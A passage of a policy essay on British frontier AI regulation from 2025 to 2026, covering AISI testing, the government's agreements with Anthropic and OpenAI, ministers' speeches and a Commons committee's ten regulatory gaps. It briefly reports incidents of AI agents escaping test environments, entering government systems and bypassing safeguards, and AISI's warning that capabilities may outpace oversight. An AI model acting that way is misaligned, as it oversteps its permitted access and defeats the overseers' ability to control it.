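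Kyle also told the Munich audience that AISI's testing was "not a barrier to market access". This was compatible with the bill he had described, since a company can be required to submit a model for testing without needing permission to release it. But a duty to submit to tests would not have stopped a developer from releasing a model in which AISI had found a serious fault.

### Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

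The press release on AISI's new name also announced a partnership with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute tests. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), signed by Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is mostly about using AI. They would explore how Anthropic's tools could help people find government information and services online. They also hoped to work together on scientific research, the supply chain for advanced AI and support for start-ups, and to use Anthropic's data on how people use its models. On safety, the company would continue its existing research with AISI.

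DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed on 21 July. It is more ambitious about the public sector, naming justice, defence and security, and education technology as possible areas. OpenAI might also take part in AI Growth Zones, the places the government was choosing for data centres and other AI infrastructure, and share more technical information with AISI.

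Both documents say they are voluntary and not legally binding, and that they do not prejudge future purchases. The government did not commit to buying anything, and neither company promised to give AISI a particular model or to wait for its results.

Critics feared such agreements would bring the government too close to companies it was supposed to regulate. DESIblitz (2025) reports that opponents of a similar deal with Google that month called it "dangerously naive", because it could make the public sector dependent on technology firms and make those firms harder for politicians to regulate. Tech Policy Press' *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership* objects to the secrecy of the process and cites a government source who said the Google deal had not gone out to public tender because no money was changing hands. Martha Dark of Foxglove, a group that campaigns against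 abuses by technology companies, called the government's approach to the industry "credulous".

The agreements cannot explain the bill's first delay, because Kyle had already missed the Christmas target when he signed with Anthropic. Although DSIT did not formally regulate OpenAI or Anthropic, Kyle was asking them for investment and help with public services while his department drafted the law that would impose duties on them.

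The worry about dependence was reasonable too. Anthropic later announced that DSIT had chosen it to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, and said that the project built on the memorandum. The assistant would start by advising people looking for work. Kyle had promised to make AISI independent, which would have put some distance between the scientists testing Anthropic's models and the department using them, but AISI was still part of DSIT when he left.

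## Liz Kendall's case for regulating use and building British AI

When Kendall succeeded Kyle in September 2025, Labour had promised in its manifesto to regulate frontier developers but had not published proposals for doing so. She gave her first speech on AI in the job on 28 January 2026, and the published text, *Liz Kendall’s speech at Bloomberg* (2026), does not mention the AI bill. She described AI as "the engine of economic power and of hard power" and said that Britain should not be content with third place behind the United States and China. She wanted British companies, foreign allies and AISI's expertise to give the country more influence over a technology it largely buys from abroad.

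### Winning on adoption

Kendall wanted Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country, but did not propose to outbuild the United States or China in data centres. She argued that the countries which gained most from earlier general-purpose technologies were the ones that adopted them most widely, whoever made the original discovery. The government would aim to train 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030, and would set up an AI Growth Lab where companies could try out new products.

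She also wanted to concentrate public money on a few strengths, in fields such as life sciences, financial services and defence, as Britain had done with Olympic sport. After Britain won only one gold medal at the 1996 Olympics, funders gave most to the best-performing sports, and by 2016 the British team was second in the medal table.

Kendall promoted light regulation as one of Britain's attractions, saying "We don't stymie business with unnecessary red tape". But she said that Britain would succeed only if people were confident that the technology was safe. Her plan relied on millions of people choosing to use AI, so it was unusually vulnerable to a loss of public trust. MPs later cited this vulnerability to argue for a law.

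### Sovereignty as leverage

Three months later Kendall gave a darker speech at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (2026), she said that AI models had gone from doing tasks a toddler can do to surpassing "PHD level intelligence" in about seven years, and that their capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight. If that trend continued, by the end of 2027 AI would do in hours what takes software engineers weeks. She also said that five companies controlled 70% of the world's AI computing power, up from around 60% a year earlier.

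Kendall did not say what was doubling, but her forecast about software engineers suggests she meant the length of the tasks a model can complete. This is a common measure, but it is narrower than intelligence. The figure on computing power matters more to her case, because whoever owns the machines can decide who uses them and on what terms.

Kendall's answer was "AI sovereignty", by which she meant fewer dependencies in the areas that matter most and more leverage over the rest. Some countries use the phrase to mean making everything at home, from chips to applications. Kendall wanted Britain to keep buying the best foreign technology while trying to become "an indispensable partner" to other countries.

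The main instrument was Sovereign AI, a £500 million fund for British AI companies. Kendall had launched it on 16 April with the slogan that Britain must be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker". According to *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI* (2026), an investment committee chooses the companies without political interference. The companies can also get free time on the country's largest supercomputers and visa decisions for foreign recruits within one working day. The fund's first two direct investments were in Callosum, which builds AI infrastructure, and Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, a leading scientist at DeepMind. DeepMind began in London but has belonged to Google since 2014, the kind of loss to America that Kendall had complained about at Bloomberg.

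The fund is tiny compared with worldwide spending on AI, which Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, put at more than £2 trillion a year, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). That is at least four thousand times the size of the fund. The fund could not pay for a British rival to OpenAI, and Kendall did not suggest that it would. She put more hope in specialised hardware, where she thought newcomers still had openings. By her estimate, 5% of the market for AI chips would bring in $50 billion a year in the early 2030s. A British company that made a component nobody else could supply would give ministers leverage, but only after years, and only if the company stayed British.

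Kendall also looked to allies as a source of influence. She wanted Britain to invest jointly with "middle powers", advanced economies other than the United States and China, and to set standards with them for how people use AI. She mentioned existing partnerships with Germany, France, Canada and Japan. Britain also chaired the international network of AI security institutes, which was to publish best practice on evaluating models that July. She insisted that none of this weakened the relationship with Washington.

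### The end of the AI bill

While Kendall was making this case, the government stopped promising a law on frontier models. In January 2026 it said that existing regulators should deal with AI at the point of use, much as Donelan's white paper had proposed in 2023. The King's Speech of May 2026 included a Regulating for Growth Bill but no AI bill. In a Lords debate on 4 June, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), one peer said that ministers, who were legislating on cybersecurity across the economy, "have hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety" for fear of impeding growth.

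Kendall's speeches include points that could be used to argue against the bill, though she did not use them that way. At the launch of the fund, she complained that a law can take a year to pass and that the Online Safety Act took about eight years. She was explaining why the fund needed independence from Whitehall, but Donelan had used the same point about speed to defend voluntary commitments.

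Kendall's account of the dangers supports regulating developers rather than use. If five companies hold most of the computing power and models improve every few months, a few decisions by developers affect every sector at once. Building British companies might eventually reduce dependence on those five, but a British frontier developer would need as much supervision as an American one.

### Grok and the New Delhi summit

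Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was producing sexualised fake images of women and children without their consent. Kendall said at Bloomberg that she had "stood up to Elon Musk and X" and demanded that they disable Grok's ability to make such images. She said the images were contrary to British values and British law.

The case supports her approach in one respect: ministers did not need a law on frontier models to object, because Parliament had already legislated against the harm. But Kendall's response went beyond regulating use. She wanted the company to change what its product could do, which is a demand on the developer, rather than simply asking the police to pursue the people who typed the requests. She could make that demand forcefully because the images were plainly unlawful and anyone could see them. If a model helped an amateur make a biological weapon, there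 might be no such public evidence before somebody used it.

The AI summit in New Delhi that February suited Kendall's priorities better than the Bletchley summit did. David Lammy, the Deputy Prime Minister, led for Britain with Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister in her department. A year earlier, Britain had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, complaining that it neglected national security. But in New Delhi its own main message was that AI could bring growth and better public services, and it endorsed the summit's declaration.

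### AISI and Mythos

Security returned to the centre of Kendall's case in April, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, could discover previously unknown weaknesses in computer systems. AISI tested the model and confirmed the claim. Kendall told an audience at the Royal United Services Institute that people around the world had praised AISI's analysis, and that many countries wanted to work with Britain on these problems. This was her best evidence that cooperation works, because a British public body had examined one of the world's most dangerous models without the government needing a statute to arrange it.

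Mythos was also a favourable case for a voluntary system, because Anthropic had already announced what the model could do and independent confirmation made the announcement more credible. A company that expected an embarrassing result would have less reason to take part, and AISI had no power to compel it.

Kendall noted that other models soon showed similar abilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that powerful open-source models were close behind. One company's cooperation may therefore give defenders only a little extra time. Regulation at the point of use is also least effective against threats like hacking.

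### Would a pause be a "double betrayal"?

Some people, including MPs, wanted to go much further than the AI bill and pause AI development. Kendall told the same audience that a pause would be a "double betrayal", of British talent and of British interests. She said it would show inventors and investors that Britain was closed to new ideas and leave other nations to exploit the technology to Britain's disadvantage.

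This is a good argument against Britain pausing alone, but most campaigners want something else. The campaign group PauseAI, for instance, asks for an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful systems, which would bind the foreign rivals Kendall was worried about. She could have replied that such a treaty is unlikely, but that diplomatic obstacle would not make the campaigners guilty of betrayal.

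They also dispute what is at stake. Speaking on the BBC in December 2026, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an investor in Anthropic, called for a pause in AI training. Methven (2026), in *Who’ll Fight for Us Fleshbags in a World of Super-Powerful AI?*, quotes his warning of "human extinction in the next few years". Somebody who believes this won't be much moved by the prospect of Britain losing investment. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary in Burnham's government, told LBC radio that he did not think a pause was possible, partly because the frontier companies are American. Methven replies that a pause certainly won't be possible if Britain has already given up.

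### Narayan keeps the options open

Kendall lost her post when Burnham abolished DSIT in July 2026. In September, Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Narayan about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) replied that the safety and security of the British people was the overriding priority and that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", without committing them to a law. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that by 8 October the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

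Later that month the government moved less visibly towards compulsion by tabling a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms, wherever in the world the companies are based. The duty Kyle had promised would require every leading developer to submit to testing, whereas this power would take effect only when a minister chose to use it. It would still give the state a legal basis for testing, which AISI had never had.

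### The committee's ten gaps

On 18 November, Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its own answer, *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report starts from the premise Kendall had stated at Bloomberg, that people will not adopt AI unless they trust it. The committee puts the potential gain at up to £38 billion of extra output a year, and an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It says trust has suffered from recent incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. It therefore treats safety law as a condition of growth, whereas Kendall had presented light regulation as an attraction. Seven of the committee's eleven members are Labour MPs, so much of this criticism came from the government's own side.

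The committee lists ten gaps in Britain's framework:

1. The law does not define acceptable harms or thresholds of risk.
2. No statutory power gives the state access to models.
3. Nobody independent has to verify companies' safety claims.
4. Controls are too weak on training, on containment and on how companies use models internally before release.
5. Developers need not produce evidence of safety before a release.
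6. They need not report incidents.
7. The state lacks powers to restrict or halt deployment.
8. Safeguards are insufficient for releases that nobody can reverse.
9. People harmed by AI lack adequate routes to compensation or other redress.
10. Whistleblowers lack sufficient protection.

This goes well beyond Kyle's bill. A legal duty to let AISI test models would have closed the second gap and helped with the third, but it would not have let anyone stop a release. The eighth gap concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer cannot recall one after finding a fault, so testing after release is of limited use. The ninth would matter to the hospital patient given the wrong dose and the job applicant rejected by a biased recruitment tool.

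The committee praises AISI but says that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will hear about incidents, or that a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from AISI's. It does not think one law would be enough, and suggests combining targeted rules with a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. It also accepts that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, and that Chinese open-weight models are cheap and hard to control once released. These facts are the main difficulty for any British law, and the government soon made them central to its case.

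### Would a British law cost access?

At the end of November, AISI wrote to Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that capabilities might advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though this was highly uncertain. Burnham read from the letter to senior MPs the next day, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months.

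Burnham offered four principles. Humans should keep control of AI at every level, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve good ends. Byrne said these echoed his committee's report. They overlap heavily with the gaps it lists, but Burnham offered them to start a conversation about global rules that would continue through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The government hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20. Business Quarter notes that Burnham kept open the option of introducing protections before those talks finish.

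On 6 December Reynolds argued against a British AI law, telling the BBC that the problem would be if the country legislated and "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He made the same objection to compulsory testing before release and to laws that would slow AI down. In his view, having rules and nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the players and no rules. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that people want "emotionally satisfying" steps. Reynolds preferred to prepare for the risks, work with other countries and build "sovereign capability", which is close to Kendall's programme.

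Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right legally, since governments regularly impose conditions on foreign goods. A foreign carmaker, for example, has to meet British safety standards to sell cars here. Reynolds objects on commercial grounds that developers might leave.

The big American companies still sell in the European Union despite its AI Act. But the EU's market is several times larger than Britain's, and its law does not make every developer hand over a model to a government laboratory before release. If Britain required this, companies would have to do more to reach fewer customers. A company would have little reason to abandon a rich country over a few weeks of testing that it already allows voluntarily, but it might have a strong reason if the government had an open-ended power to block releases. Reynolds did not distinguish between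 these cases, and gave no example of a company threatening to leave.

Officials have a narrower worry, which Constantin attributes to the Guardian, that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if the government creates a regulator. This is more plausible than a general withdrawal, and recalls the Blair Institute's case against making AISI a regulator. Companies might give a regulator only what the law required. AISI's access is also valuable, since it recently found that two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours. But the worry also supports much of the committee's case, because it implies that companies could reduce AISI's access whenever they disliked British policy.

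Metreweli's speech the day before had the same difficulty. She wanted independent testing before release to become standard, as it is for aircraft and medicines, and compared the vast sums spent on AI with AISI's £80 million a year. But according to Methven, she did not want a law because she thought it would be too slow. Her comparison is awkward for that position, because the law requires makers of aircraft and medicines to prove their products are safe before selling them.

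Reynolds's argument is strongest on the danger AISI raised in its letter. A company can use AI to build better AI inside an American laboratory without selling anything in Britain. Byrne's conditions of sale would reach that work only indirectly, for example by requiring evidence of how the company had trained and contained a model before offering it to British customers. The US government could act directly. Parliament has much more power over a hacking tool or chatbot on sale in Britain, and the clause the government tabled in October suggests that some ministers thought so too. Reynolds's warning about access would also apply to that clause if ministers ever used it against a company that refused to cooperate.
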